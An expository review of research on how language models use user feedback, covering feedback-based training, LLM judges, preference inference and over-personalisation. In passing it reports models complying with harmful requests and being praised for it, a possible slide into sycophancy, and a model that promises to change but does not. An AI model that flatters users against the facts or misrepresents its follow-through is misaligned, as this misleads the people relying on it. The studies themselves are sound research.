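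If two of the eight succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. (In practice, the rewards are also discounted so that early successes count for more.) The score applies to the whole conversation, so nobody has to label which reply made good use of a hint. Over many problems, training reinforces habits that tend to turn a wrong answer into a right one. This improves the model's in-context learning, so users still benefit after release.

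After RL2F training on maths, Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on HardMath2. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a single answer to each problem, only slightly improved Flash's use of feedback. RL2F's benefits also carried over to other subjects. With a teacher's help, Flash improved from 20.5 to 23.6 per cent on ARC-AGI, from 33.3 to 37.0 on programming problems and from 42 to 56 on Linguini. The average gain was seven points, but two thirds of it came from Linguini. Single-answer training left the average unchanged. On ten further tasks without a teacher, including mazes, poker and Wordle, RL2F raised Flash's average from 46.9 to 51.7, although Flash got slightly worse at editing code and at a word-chaining game.

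The untrained Flash model made the same first mistake on the differential equation. The teacher pointed to the faulty assumption, but the model wrote that it would "stick with my answer" and repeated it. After another hint, it gave the same answer a third time, now without any written reasoning. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that such models lack *in-context plasticity*, the ability to change their predictions in response to new information in the context. The comparison is a little unfair to the untrained model, because the teacher's second hint told it to add a small correction to its answer, when the right answer has a different form. But the paper gives another example of the same repetition, and Jiang and colleagues found it in different models. Models can miss corrections in other ways too. When a user wrote "be concise", one leading model promised to be brief in future but did not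 shorten the long answer it had already given.

Cook and colleagues found similar benefits in a smaller model, the 12-billion-weight Gemma 3. Training it to use feedback on maths also helped it use feedback on code, and vice versa. It trained on conversations of at most four turns but kept improving for up to ten. When a user revealed a maths problem one piece at a time, the training raised accuracy from 62.7 to 69.9 per cent, still far below the 94 per cent the trained model reached when it saw the whole problem at once. An extra training stage with examples of useful questions made the model more than five times as likely to ask for clarification.

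In all this training, the teacher had the answer or test results, so there were few cases where the student would have done better to hold its ground against a mistaken teacher. Klissarov and colleagues ask whether the method might encourage sycophancy, which is agreeing with users more than the facts warrant, but they didn't test for it.

### Is real users' feedback too noisy to help?

Real users usually have no answer key, and their complaints can be vague, mistaken or a matter of taste. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied such complaints in two large collections of real conversations. In later turns, more than half of users' messages contained feedback, most of it negative. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini write new versions of replies that had drawn complaints, many of which came from older and weaker models. It wrote one version from the original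 request alone and another from the request, the old reply and the complaint.

A reward model then compared the two versions. In one of the collections, it rated the version informed by the complaint higher 48 per cent of the time when its input included the complaint, and only 19 per cent of the time when it didn't. Liu and colleagues also trained two small models on the new replies. Compared with training on replies written from scratch, training on the informed ones mostly improved scores on a set of short questions but lowered them on longer, harder ones. In one case, the score on the harder set was 31.8 with informed replies and 51.7 without. The paper's title describes user feedback as "noisy as a learning signal", and even praise could mislead, since users sometimes praised models that had complied with harmful requests.

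Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that much of the trouble comes from how researchers score the answers. To know what a good revision had to fix, they took strong answers to 500 hard questions and had a model make four versions of each, planting an error in a different way each time. For example, it might shorten a database command so that it deleted every user's account instead of only the inactive ones. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the 2,000 damaged answers, with and without a short complaint. A third model, which was given the fix for each error, checked whether the revision had removed it.

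| Share of problems fixed | Without the complaint | With the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 49% | 81% |
| Real users' complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real users' complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

The complaints about planted errors in the table included the correction, but vaguer complaints also helped. Naming only the problem raised the share of errors fixed by about 6 percentage points for Gemini and 17 for Qwen. Saying little more than "wrong" raised it by about 3 points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen.

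Don-Yehiya and colleagues then asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to judge which of the two revisions was better, without showing it the complaint. They focused on cases where only the informed revision had fixed the problem, so the right choice was clear. In real conversations, the judge picked the fixed answer only 34 per cent of the time for Gemini's revisions and 54 per cent for Qwen's.

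When an original answer and its damaged copy differed only in the planted error, the judge preferred the original at least 96 per cent of the time. But a revision written without feedback contains more changes of style, such as tone and formatting, and the judge seems to reward these changes even when the error is still there. Judges also do worse on errors they couldn't have fixed themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it chose the fixed answer in 88 per cent of cases where it had been able to fix the error unaided, and in 72 per cent of cases where it had needed the complaint. A developer who uses such a judge to compare models could therefore give a model a lower score for acting on its users' feedback.

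This bias explains part of the earlier result. Liu's reward model scored the informed replies much higher when it could see the user's complaint. But 48 per cent is still only a draw, so other differences between the studies probably matter too. Liu and colleagues compared the informed reply with a new one written from scratch by a better model, and having the old, weak reply in view may have made the informed version worse. In the later study, both versions started from the same reply. That study also dropped about half of the real complaints because they reflected personal taste or circumstances, and it judged only whether the revision dealt with the complaint, which favours the version written with the complaint in view.

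The later study's evidence from planted errors is more reliable than its evidence from real complaints. On planted errors, the automatic check agreed well with a human annotator, with a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On real complaints, kappa was only 0.24, so the rises from 70 to 89 per cent and from 26 to 53 per cent are rough estimates.

The two papers' findings also conflict less than their titles suggest. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to apply to training, but they tested only revision within a conversation. Liu's most discouraging results came from training. Both could be right, because a complaint can help a model fix one reply and still be poor data for training a model that will answer other people.

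### Have newer models closed the gap?

The models that levelled off in *Feedback Friction* date from late 2024 and early 2025. The newer Gemini 3 Flash nearly closed the gap in the planted-error test, repairing 96 per cent of the errors when the corrections contained the fix.

Progress on harder problems is less complete. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) reports that GPT-5, when told after each attempt whether it was right, reached 92.2 per cent on a relatively easy maths test and 82.8 per cent on the harder OmniMath problems. When the smaller GPT-5 mini supplied the feedback instead, GPT-5 did slightly better on the easy test but reached only 74.5 per cent on OmniMath. GPT-5 mini solved only 62.5 per cent of those problems on its first try, so its feedback wasn't reliable enough. A strong model faces the same difficulty when its user knows less about the subject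 than it does.

These tests use different problems and teachers from the ones in *Feedback Friction*, so we can't tell from them how much of the original gap remains. They also leave out the strongest models of late 2026. But they suggest that whether a model uses a correction depends a lot on how much work the correction leaves to it. If the manager tells the chatbot that the 14th is a Wednesday, it only has to check the date and change it. If she tells it that its estimate of the building's heating costs is too high, it has to find its own mistake and redo the sum, and it may well give her the same figure again.

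## Can a model infer what one person wants from a few reactions?

The manager of the flats wants her notices two sentences long, but a solicitor writing to the same tenants might want every date and legal duty spelled out. Because the right length depends on the user, the chatbot has to infer it from that user's reactions, and it may get only three or four of them.

Preference learning is also harder to test. Suppose a chatbot's replies please more users once it has read their feedback. It may have learned what each user likes, or it may just be writing better replies that would please most people. To distinguish the two, researchers have to give the model different feedback histories and check whether its replies differ accordingly.

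### Does a different history produce a different reply?

One test gives a model the same request and the same two replies, one short and one long, in two separate trials. In one trial the model sees feedback from somebody who likes short replies, and in the other it sees feedback from somebody who likes long ones. Each time, it must choose the reply that person would prefer. A model that ignores the feedback will make the same choice both times and score 50 per cent, however well it predicts what people prefer in general.

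In 2025, *In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation* tested models using synthetic preferences that could make any of the candidate replies the best one. Off-the-shelf models struggled both to predict which reply a user would prefer and to write a suitable one. Fine-tuned models with only seven or eight billion weights did better, and the paper calls fine-tuning "almost necessary" for models to use such feedback.

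Fine-tuning can also teach a model a shortcut. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied reward models trained to read a user's past choices, each a pair of replies labelled "chosen" and "rejected". On one dataset, including these choices raised a model's accuracy on its training data from 48 to 97 per cent. But when the researchers swapped the labels, so that a user who had always picked the short reply now appeared to pick the long one, only 14 per cent of the models' correct predictions changed on average.

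Even a perfect model wouldn't change every prediction when the labels are swapped, because some replies are better for everybody. But on that dataset the model did no better than chance without the user's history, which suggests that general quality did little to predict users' choices there. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models were relying on other clues in the history, such as which questions the user had asked. They improved accuracy by up to 5.85 percentage points with a method that turns each past choice into a small, temporary change to some of the model's weights. The change raises the scores of replies similar to the chosen one and lowers those of replies similar to the rejected one, so swapping the labels reverses it.

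A model that predicts choices better won't necessarily write better replies. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) scored models' replies by how many words they shared with what the users had written. Methods whose reward models differed by 20 points in accuracy produced almost identical output. Putting the user's examples in the context worked better than every method that used a reward model to steer the writing, at least in models with three billion weights or more. This result is compatible with the earlier counterfactual test, in which unassisted models struggled, because it shows only that examples in the context beat the alternatives. Word overlap is also a crude guide to whether the user would have liked a reply.

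### Training a model to learn tastes

A model can learn to infer preferences before it interacts with real users. Lau, Choi and colleagues built an early example, the Preference Pretrained Transformer, in *Personalized Adaptation via In-Context Preference Learning* (2024). Its training data came from several groups of people with different tastes. The model saw a series of questions, each with the answer one group had preferred and the answer it had rejected, and had to predict that group's next choice. The input didn't identify the group, so the model had to infer it from the earlier choices to predict well.

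For each choice, training reduces the loss

−log σ(β [log(M(chosen) / R(chosen)) − log(M(rejected) / R(rejected))]).

M is the probability the model gives an answer after reading the history, R is the probability a fixed reference model gives it, β sets how far the model may move from the reference, and σ is the S-shaped function 1 / (1 + e^−x). Suppose there are four possible answers and the reference gives each a probability of 0.25. If the untrained model does the same, its loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. If it then learns to give the chosen answer 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, the difference in brackets becomes log 4 and, with β = 1, the loss falls to −log 0.8 ≈ 0.22.

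Once the model is trained, the user asks a question, the model offers two answers, and the user picks one. The question and the choice are then added to the context for the next round.

The experiment was tiny and involved no language. It used three groups of users, and each question was a list of three numbers with four possible answers. The rewards from the model's choices rose over 15 rounds. The model also outperformed a method that trained a separate model for each group and searched for the best blend of the three. It worked for users whose tastes mixed those of several groups, too. However, the test questions came from the training set, so the experiment gives little evidence of how the model would handle new questions.

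Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *FSPO*, applied a similar idea to a real language model, the three-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2. FSPO stands for few-shot preference optimisation, and "few-shot" means that the model gets only a few examples. Training repeats these steps:

1. Pick a synthetic user and a few of that user's past choices. For example, a family-minded user has chosen a museum trip with the children over a bar crawl.
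2. Pick another question the same user has judged. The user wants a plan for five days in Mexico and prefers a family-friendly stretch of coast to the nightlife of Cancún.
3. Give the model the past choices and the new question, and adjust its weights to make the preferred answer more likely compared with the other.
4. Move on to another user, whose tastes may be the opposite.

In a variant, the model first writes a description of the user from the past choices and then uses the description in its answer.

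A few choices can't contain much information. Four choices between two options can separate at most 2⁴ = 16 kinds of user, and eight can separate at most 256. A model can be more specific only if it has learned which tastes tend to go together. If people who pick museums over bars also tend to want quiet hotels, picking a museum is evidence of both preferences. The model learns these patterns from its training data, which makes the data very important. Singh and colleagues generated more than a million synthetic preferences to supply it.

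Their synthetic users were often too vague at first. A character with no stated diet might prefer a vegan cake in one question and a steakhouse in another. GPT-4o therefore added details to each description until the description settled the choice. This cut the randomness of the choices from 0.64 to 0.13, on a scale where a coin toss scores 0.69. The researchers also had models generate several viewpoints before answering a question, because otherwise the answers were too alike to reveal a user's preferences.

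### Do the results carry over to real people?

With synthetic users, FSPO's replies beat those of an unpersonalised model 87 per cent of the time, averaged over three kinds of task. Real people tested only one of these, which involved general questions such as how to choose a hobby. On that task, FSPO's win rate was 82.6 per cent with synthetic users and 68.2 per cent with 50 real people, who each judged 11 questions. Real people also preferred FSPO to a model fine-tuned on varied answers 72.3 per cent of the time.

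Some of the 14-point gap comes from how the researchers scored the synthetic users. A language model made these users' choices, and the researchers dropped any pair where its choice changed when they reversed the order of the answers. That removes many of the close calls. Real people had to judge those too, and their tastes hadn't been edited to make them consistent. If they had no real preference on 44 per cent of the questions and picked at random, a model that won 82.6 per cent of the rest would score about 68 per cent overall. Nobody measured how often they were indifferent, so this shows only that indifference could explain the gap. The model may also have misjudged real people more often.

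A win over an unpersonalised model can also come from better writing. With synthetic users, a version tuned on preferences without personalisation won 72.4 per cent of the time on the same task. Most of FSPO's advantage over the original model could therefore have come from preference tuning in general. The study with real people had no equivalent of the counterfactual test, which would have meant showing participants replies written for a different participant.

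*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reports a similar result for another method, tested with real people against a stronger baseline. Each of 28 volunteers made 15 choices, which the system used to estimate how much that person cared about various features of a reply. It then adapted GPT-4o's replies to each volunteer, and the volunteers preferred the adapted version 67 per cent of the time. With so few volunteers, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 57 to 77 per cent.

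Both studies asked people to choose between two replies. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, found much weaker results with ordinary conversations, which are messier. They had a model list the traits and preferences of real chatbot users from their past conversations, and human annotators checked the list. An extra 22 per cent of the entries were doubtful or wrong compared with synthetic conversations. In more than half of the doubtful entries, the model had mistaken a single event for a lasting trait. For instance, after one request for a translation, it noted that the user "is learning French".

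Even when five language models received only user traits that annotators considered relevant, the annotators rated 54.6 per cent of the personalised replies no better than generic ones. Replies from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly above neutral on average, while some open-weight models made their replies worse by personalising them. Language model judges gave higher ratings than the annotators did. Several open-weight judges also favoured replies that openly mentioned a trait, as in "Given your interest in machine learning", while the annotators showed almost no preference for such replies.

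The annotators were judging for strangers, though, and the requests came from a separate collection, not from the users themselves. A reply that seemed no better to an annotator might have suited the user better. FSPO's participants judged for themselves, so it is better evidence of whether a person's own choices can help, while the study by Zhang and colleagues better shows how easily a model misreads someone who wasn't trying to teach it.

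### Why a choice doesn't show how much someone cares

Suppose the manager likes notices to be short and formal. If the chatbot has to choose between a short, chatty notice and a long, formal one, the right choice depends on whether she cares more about length or formality. Her past choices may not show this, because someone who mildly prefers a short notice and someone who can't stand a long one will both pick the short one when they see the two side by side.

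Repeated choices reveal something about the strength of a preference, because people with mild preferences are less consistent, but further choices soon stop adding information. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, combine the formula for choices that developers use to fit reward models with a common psychological model of decisions. In that model, evidence for the two options drifts back and forth at random until it reaches a threshold on one side. The stronger the preference, the faster the drift and the sooner the decision. In the table below, each choice of the short notice counts as +1 and each choice of the long one as −1, and time is in arbitrary units.

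| Strength of preference for short notices | How often she picks the short one | Average choice | Average decision time | Average choice ÷ average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.46 | 0.23 | 2 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.19 | 4 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.96 | 0.12 | 8 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 1.00 | 0.06 | 16 |

Between the last two rows, the preference doubles in strength and the decision time halves, but the choices hardly change. The average choice divided by the average time therefore rises in proportion to the strength of the preference.

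Sun and colleagues prove that choices alone can leave a simplified transformer with a lasting error in its estimate of a person's preferences. Their transformer averages the choices in its context and multiplies the result by numbers it learned in training. Suppose it has learned to multiply by 2.16, which correctly converts an average choice of 0.46 into a preference strength of 1. If someone's true strength is 8, their average choice is close to 1, so the transformer estimates a strength of about 2.16. More examples won't correct this error, because they only make the average more precise.

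The proof covers a transformer with a single layer and a simple form of attention. A deeper network could in principle learn to undo the curve, so the proof doesn't establish a limit for today's chatbots. But the researchers found the same weakness in GPT-2, a small, older language model that they trained on simulated choices. It predicted 92.5 per cent of choices correctly for the kinds of people it had trained on and 69.4 per cent for a new kind. When they added decision times, accuracy rose to 87.5 per cent for the new kind and fell by two points for the familiar kinds.

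The gain was smaller with real people. In an existing dataset, 42 participants had chosen between pairs of foods. For people outside its training data, the model correctly predicted 63.1 per cent of choices after 16 examples without decision times, and 70.5 per cent with them. After four examples, the figures were 58.1 and 60.5 per cent, so decision times added little when the model had seen only a few choices.

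In the theory, response times remove the error only after averaging over many people with identical preferences, since a single decision may be quick or slow by chance. They would be even less reliable in a chat, where the manager might take ten minutes to answer because she disliked the draft or because the phone rang. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to collect reliably. In conversation, though, she can show how much she cares more simply, through her wording. "A bit long" and "nobody will ever read this" are both criticisms, but the second is much stronger. If the chatbot still can't tell how much she cares, it could ask her.

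### Finding a preference in a long history

A preference may also be buried in months of other conversation. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 synthetic users and histories of 2,000 to 247,000 tokens. Each user expressed the same preferences in four ways. For example, a traveller who wants quiet hotels could say so outright, mention it while discussing something else, hint at it by asking who on earth enjoys lobby music, or describe several trips in separate conversations and leave the model to notice that the noisy hotels were the disappointing ones.

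The researchers then asked for a recommendation without mentioning the preference. Another model rated whether the answers showed awareness of the preference, fitted it and were useful. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did best, but their scores fell as the preferences became less explicit and the histories grew longer. The other models' scores fell less, possibly because they seldom used preferences in their answers anyway. At 142,000 tokens, scores fell further when more of the unrelated conversation came between the preference and the question.

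A one-sentence reminder to review the user's past preferences helped considerably. For the GPT-5 models at 142,000 tokens, it worked about as well as searching the history and giving the model the five most relevant exchanges. These models could evidently find the preference themselves but didn't always do so without the reminder. Searching worked better than the reminder for two other models at that length, and for the GPT-5 models at 247,000 tokens.

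Models did worse when they had to extend a preference to something new. Someone who buys cruelty-free, eco-friendly cosmetics may well want eco-friendly cleaning products too, but the models often failed to infer this. With a reminder, most models did better on these new cases than they had on the original preferences without one. The GPT-5 models also improved but stayed below their scores on the original preferences. A separate risk is that a model extends a preference too far.

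The scores should be read with caution for two reasons. The awareness rating rewards answers for mentioning the preference, but annotators in the study by Zhang and colleagues barely valued such mentions. The multiple-choice questions also made the models look better than they were. If a user dislikes noisy hotels, the three wrong options may all be noisy, so a model can pick the odd one out without knowing anything about the user. Guo and colleagues got lower and more believable scores when they showed one option at a time and asked whether it was suitable.

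*JARVIS-Bench* (2026) tested how well 54 models could infer preferences from records of real users' daily lives, supplemented with synthetic events. The models had anything from no memory of the user to a lifelong record. The paper describes the task as "far from saturated" even for the latest GPT and Claude models.

### Does a model improve over repeated sessions?

If a model learns what someone wants, that person should have to correct it less over time. Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026) measured this in *MultiSessionCollab*, over 20 sessions with each of 100 simulated users, who brought problems in maths, logic, medicine and other subjects. Each user had three preferences about how the assistant should behave, such as ending with the key points. After every session, the assistant wrote notes on what it had learned, which it received at the start of the next session.

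With notes, an assistant based on Llama 3.3 needed an average of 1.96 corrections per session, compared with 2.98 without them, and solved 46.4 per cent of problems, up from 41.8. Most of the reduction in corrections came within the first five sessions. Sometimes the assistant did better with its own notes than with a list of the user's true preferences, apparently because the notes also recorded when each preference applied and how to satisfy it. But the smaller Qwen 2.5 solved slightly fewer problems with notes than without, until the researchers trained it to write better ones.

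The simulated users refused to use any help that came in the wrong style, which made preferences unusually important. A real student would probably copy down a correct solution even if it lacked a summary. The simulated users also stated their objections, whereas real users often move on without saying anything.

*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from less explicit reactions, tested on the same benchmark. The system scores each reply by the wording of the user's next message. "Redo" lowers the score and "thanks" raises it, and the score counts for less if the user has changed the subject. The system gradually learns which stored preferences to bring up for that user. It solved about as many problems as an assistant that wrote notes after each session, but users had to correct it less and fewer conversations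 ran out of time.

Mehri and colleagues also ran three sessions with each of 19 real people. The median coding conversation shortened from eight turns in the first session to six in the third with notes, but lengthened from eight to ten without them. The participants were acting out assigned preferences, so the assistant never had to discover a preference they couldn't state. Even so, participants found that the notes helped less when the sessions moved between writing, maths and coding, and that restating a preference during a session worked better than relying on the assistant to remember it.

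## How does a model know where a correction applies?

The chatbot mentioned earlier that answered "be concise" with only a promise had just written a long explanation of a school algebra problem. Another leading chatbot got the same instruction after a similar explanation and rewrote it in a few lines. Klissarov and colleagues print both exchanges in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* and say that the first chatbot missed the user's obvious intent.

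It understood the word "concise" but misjudged the *scope* of the correction, the set of situations the feedback is meant to apply to. The other chatbot may also have got the scope partly wrong. The user probably wanted later answers to be short too, and a good summary of one explanation doesn't show whether the next answer will be shorter.

When the manager of the flats says "too long", she could mean at least four things.

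| Reading | What should change | Words that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| This answer | The notice about the burst pipe | "Cut this one down" |
| This task | Every notice about the burst pipe, including Friday's update | "Keep these short while the water's off" |
| This kind of audience | Notices on the stairs, but not letters to the insurer | "People read these on the stairs" |
| Always | Everything the chatbot writes for her | "From now on, keep it short" |

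*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses cues like these to sort corrections given to AI coding agents. A correction "for this refactor only" expires with the task, while one that applies "in this project" becomes a rule for the whole project. If a user who likes concise answers asks for more detail "this time", the old preference stands, but asking for it "from now on" replaces that preference.

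Many corrections contain no such words, so the model has to work out the scope from the circumstances. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 756 simulated histories. In one, a researcher wants papers with Dr Chen to focus on classical methods and papers with Dr Park to use computational ones, but reveals this only through feedback on drafts. The model then gets a new request and must infer which preference applies. None of the ten models tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, exceeded 50 per cent precision or 65 per cent recall. At least half of what each model inferred was therefore wrong or irrelevant, and each missed more than a third of what the user wanted.

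### When a correction spreads too far

If a model applies a correction too narrowly, the user notices and repeats it, but if it applies the correction too broadly, the mistake may turn up weeks later in a text about something else. Researchers call this second mistake *overgeneralisation*. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) studied it in *RLVF*, using feedback such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." Models with this kind of feedback in their prompts also applied it where it wasn't relevant.

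Their remedy, C3PO, trains the boundary into the weights:

1. GPT-4 reads the feedback and writes *in-scope* requests, to which it applies. If the feedback is that Python coding questions should get code without explanation, one such request is for a basic queue class in Python.
2. GPT-4 also writes *near-scope* requests, which look similar but fall outside the feedback, such as whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing. *Out-of-scope* requests, such as when the Haitian revolution began, come from an existing collection.
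3. The model answers every request without the feedback. It then revises its in-scope answers to follow the feedback.
4. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

L = L_DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ L_SFT(out-of-scope) + λ₂ L_SFT(near-scope).

The first term compares the revised answer, as the chosen one, with the original, as the rejected one, like the loss for the Preference Pretrained Transformer. The other two terms are the average of −log(probability) for the model's original answers, so they grow if the model becomes less likely to give those answers. They protect its old behaviour where the feedback doesn't apply, and λ₁ and λ₂ set their strength.

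The researchers tested 100 pieces of feedback on a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. They measured how much each method changed the model's behaviour in the direction of the feedback, and how much it changed behaviour that should have stayed the same.

| Method | Change where the feedback applied (higher is better) | Change elsewhere (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
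| The same, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Preference training without the protective terms | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The abstract of *RLVF* reports a 30 per cent reduction in overgeneralisation. That is closer to the absolute drop of 0.35, from 0.50 to 0.15, than to the proportional drop of 70 per cent. Training without the protective terms did worse on both measures, so they clearly matter. Reasoning about whether the feedback applied mostly made the model follow it less everywhere.

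However, GPT-4 determined where the feedback applied, both in training and in most of the test. The results therefore show that a model can learn the scope that GPT-4 assigns to a correction, which may differ from the scope the user intended. C3PO also needs a training run for each piece of feedback.

### Jokes for the tax office

More recent studies mostly leave the preference in the context and test whether the model can judge where it applies. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) had ten models write formal messages to recipients such as tax officials and loan officers. Each of ten invented users had five stored preferences about things like tone, emojis and nicknames. Some preferences, such as bold formatting, suited a given message, and others didn't. One model joked to a tenant-screening company that the user's rental history was "about as empty as a salad bar at a donut convention".

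The *misapplication rate* is the share of unsuitable preferences that appeared in the messages, and the *appropriate application rate* is the share of suitable ones that did. A second run added an instruction to use only the preferences that suited the task.

| Model | Misapplied | Properly applied | Misapplied, with instruction | Properly applied, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 89% | 13% | 85% |
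| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61% | 88% | 41% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 88% | 14% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 87% | 22% | 87% |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that models which follow preferences best also misapply them most, but the correlation between the two rates is only about 0.5 across the ten models. It falls below 0.1 without the small Mistral 7B, which had the lowest rates, at 38 and 50 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro, which had the highest rates, also fits the pattern. The four models in the table applied suitable preferences about equally often, yet their misapplication rates ranged from 41 to 86 per cent, so following preferences well evidently doesn't require misapplying them.

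Models that can run with or without reasoning provide better evidence. In both families tested, turning reasoning on raised both rates. Yoon and colleagues suggest that reasoning models break a request into steps, so each stored preference becomes another step. They also suspect that training rewards models for following preferences but gives them little practice in leaving preferences out.

Adding the instruction reversed the effect of reasoning, and the reasoning version of Qwen3 did better than the ordinary version on both rates. In successful cases, the models listed the stored preferences, checked each against the recipient and task, and excluded those that didn't fit. Reasoning seems to help when the model is told to consider where each preference applies, and otherwise seems to make it follow all of them more thoroughly.

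On average, 3.3 of the five preferences were unsuitable for a given message. Even at Gemini's 13 per cent error rate, more than a third of its messages would contain at least one mistake if the mistakes were independent. These were also easy cases, because the researchers kept only those where all three annotators agreed on what was suitable.

Reminders helped less in an earlier test with everyday requests. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, told four models to judge whether each stored preference was relevant. When a preference should have been ignored, people recognised this 86 per cent of the time and the models 6 to 38 per cent. The paper reports that more capable models do worse, but when the models judged a single preference, the smallest scored lowest.

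Feng and colleagues got better results by having the model consider why the user had phrased the request that way:

P(intent | request, memory) ∝ P(request | intent, memory) × P(intent | memory).

Suppose someone who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to fall asleep to. From the stored preference alone, the model might put the probability that they want rhythmic music at 0.6. But few people want that at bedtime, and those who do would probably say so. If people who want rhythmic music would make this request without mentioning rhythm with probability 0.1, and people who want calm music would do so with probability 0.8, the probability that this person wants rhythmic music falls to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.32) ≈ 0.16. The method raised accuracy by about 35 per cent and fixed nearly 80 per cent of the known bad cases from a commercial assistant.

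Newer models can still apply a preference where it doesn't fit. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) uses 1,227 pairs of situations in which the preference and the request are the same, but only one situation calls for using the preference. In one pair, a user at a market asks which coffee to order and has a stored preference for only hand-poured, single-origin coffee. The user has plenty of credit in the first situation, but only enough for the self-serve urn in the second. When choosing between four replies, Claude Opus 5 picked the hand-poured coffee in the first situation and the cheaper coffee in the second. When it wrote its own reply to the second, it began "Skip the urn" and sent the user to another shop.

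When eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, wrote their own answers, they relied on the preference in both situations in 71 to 92 per cent of pairs. Both answers were appropriate in only 4 to 18 per cent. A stricter instruction raised Astra's share of pairs with two appropriate answers from 18 to 27 per cent. Lu and colleagues excluded answers that covered both possibilities, such as suggesting one drink if the user is alone and another with company, although a real user might be happy with such an answer. Still, the models did much better when choosing from a list of replies than when writing their own. Lu and colleagues suggest that the list may have helped by making it obvious that the model could set the preference aside.

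### Memories where they don't belong

Models can misapply stored facts about a user just as they can misapply preferences. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of over-personalisation: irrelevance, where the model brings up personal details unrelated to the question; repetition, where it reuses the same memories until its answers sound alike; and sycophancy, where it defers to the user at the expense of the facts. On the benchmark's 1,700 questions, which are based on long conversation histories, adding a memory system lowered models' scores by 26 to 61 per cent.

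On questions unrelated to anything the user had discussed, GPT-4o mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory. It scored 78 with a simple search of past conversations and 38 with MemU, a more elaborate system that summarises information about the user. The first score is mainly a ceiling, since a model without memories has no irrelevant ones to bring up. The gap between the two memory systems suggests that a more detailed picture of the user can make a model more likely to bring up irrelevant memories.

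The memory systems often retrieved something even when nothing in the history was relevant. The models then put more than twice as much attention on each token of memory as on each token of the question. Retrieving only similar memories doesn't solve this, because a question can resemble a memory that isn't needed to answer it. For example, a runner who asks when the first marathon took place doesn't need advice about her knees. Hu and colleagues tried five ways of filtering or condensing the retrieved memories. The ones that reduced over-personalisation most, by up to 20 per cent, often made the models worse at recalling relevant facts.

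Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, measured a similar trade-off on questions from *PersistBench*, a test by Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026). Filtering memories by similarity cut inappropriate use from 56 to 24 per cent of cases, but the model failed to make full use of a helpful memory in 71 per cent of cases, up from 23. Grouping memories under headings such as health, finance and schedule reduced inappropriate use by only 8.8 percentage points on average, but left the model no worse at using helpful ones. All these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because Pulipaka and colleagues searched for questions that would make models fail.

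### Why not just ask?

The chatbot could ask the manager whether she wants all her notices short or only this one. Her answer would settle the matter, but reading and answering the question takes her time. Let p be the probability that the correction covers a new case, r the cost of failing to apply it when it does, m the cost of applying it when it doesn't, and c the cost of the question. Asking is worthwhile only if

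c < min(p × r, (1 − p) × m).

If the chatbot guesses wrong about length, she can type "shorter" in five seconds. It shouldn't ask a question that takes her ten seconds to answer, however unsure it is. But if it sends letters without showing her first, and she would have to spend an hour apologizing for either mistake, it should ask even when it is 95 per cent sure that the correction applies. A 5 per cent chance of losing an hour is an average loss of three minutes, which is much longer than the ten seconds she needs to answer.

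The formula assumes that the user can answer correctly, which is harder when the question comes early. If the chatbot asked the user in the market example whether they always want hand-poured coffee, they might well say yes without thinking of a day when they could afford only the urn. If the chatbot waits until a doubtful case comes up, the question is easier to answer, and the chatbot doesn't ask about cases that never arise. But Yoon and colleagues point out that checking with the user doesn't suit automated agents, which people expect to work without supervision.

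Some systems avoid this problem by being cautious about what they store. Zhou and colleagues' system creates no lasting rule when the scope of a correction is unclear. The assistant in the *Qwen-Audio-Agent Technical Report* (2026) can save inferred preferences only after consistent evidence from several sessions, and a current request overrides anything stored. Because of this caution, users sometimes have to repeat themselves.

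Knowing a correction's scope doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Zhou and colleagues tested six models on coding tasks, using preferences taken from one user's past corrections. The models satisfied 55 per cent of the applicable preferences when they had the full list of rules, and 54 per cent when they had only the rules relevant to the task.

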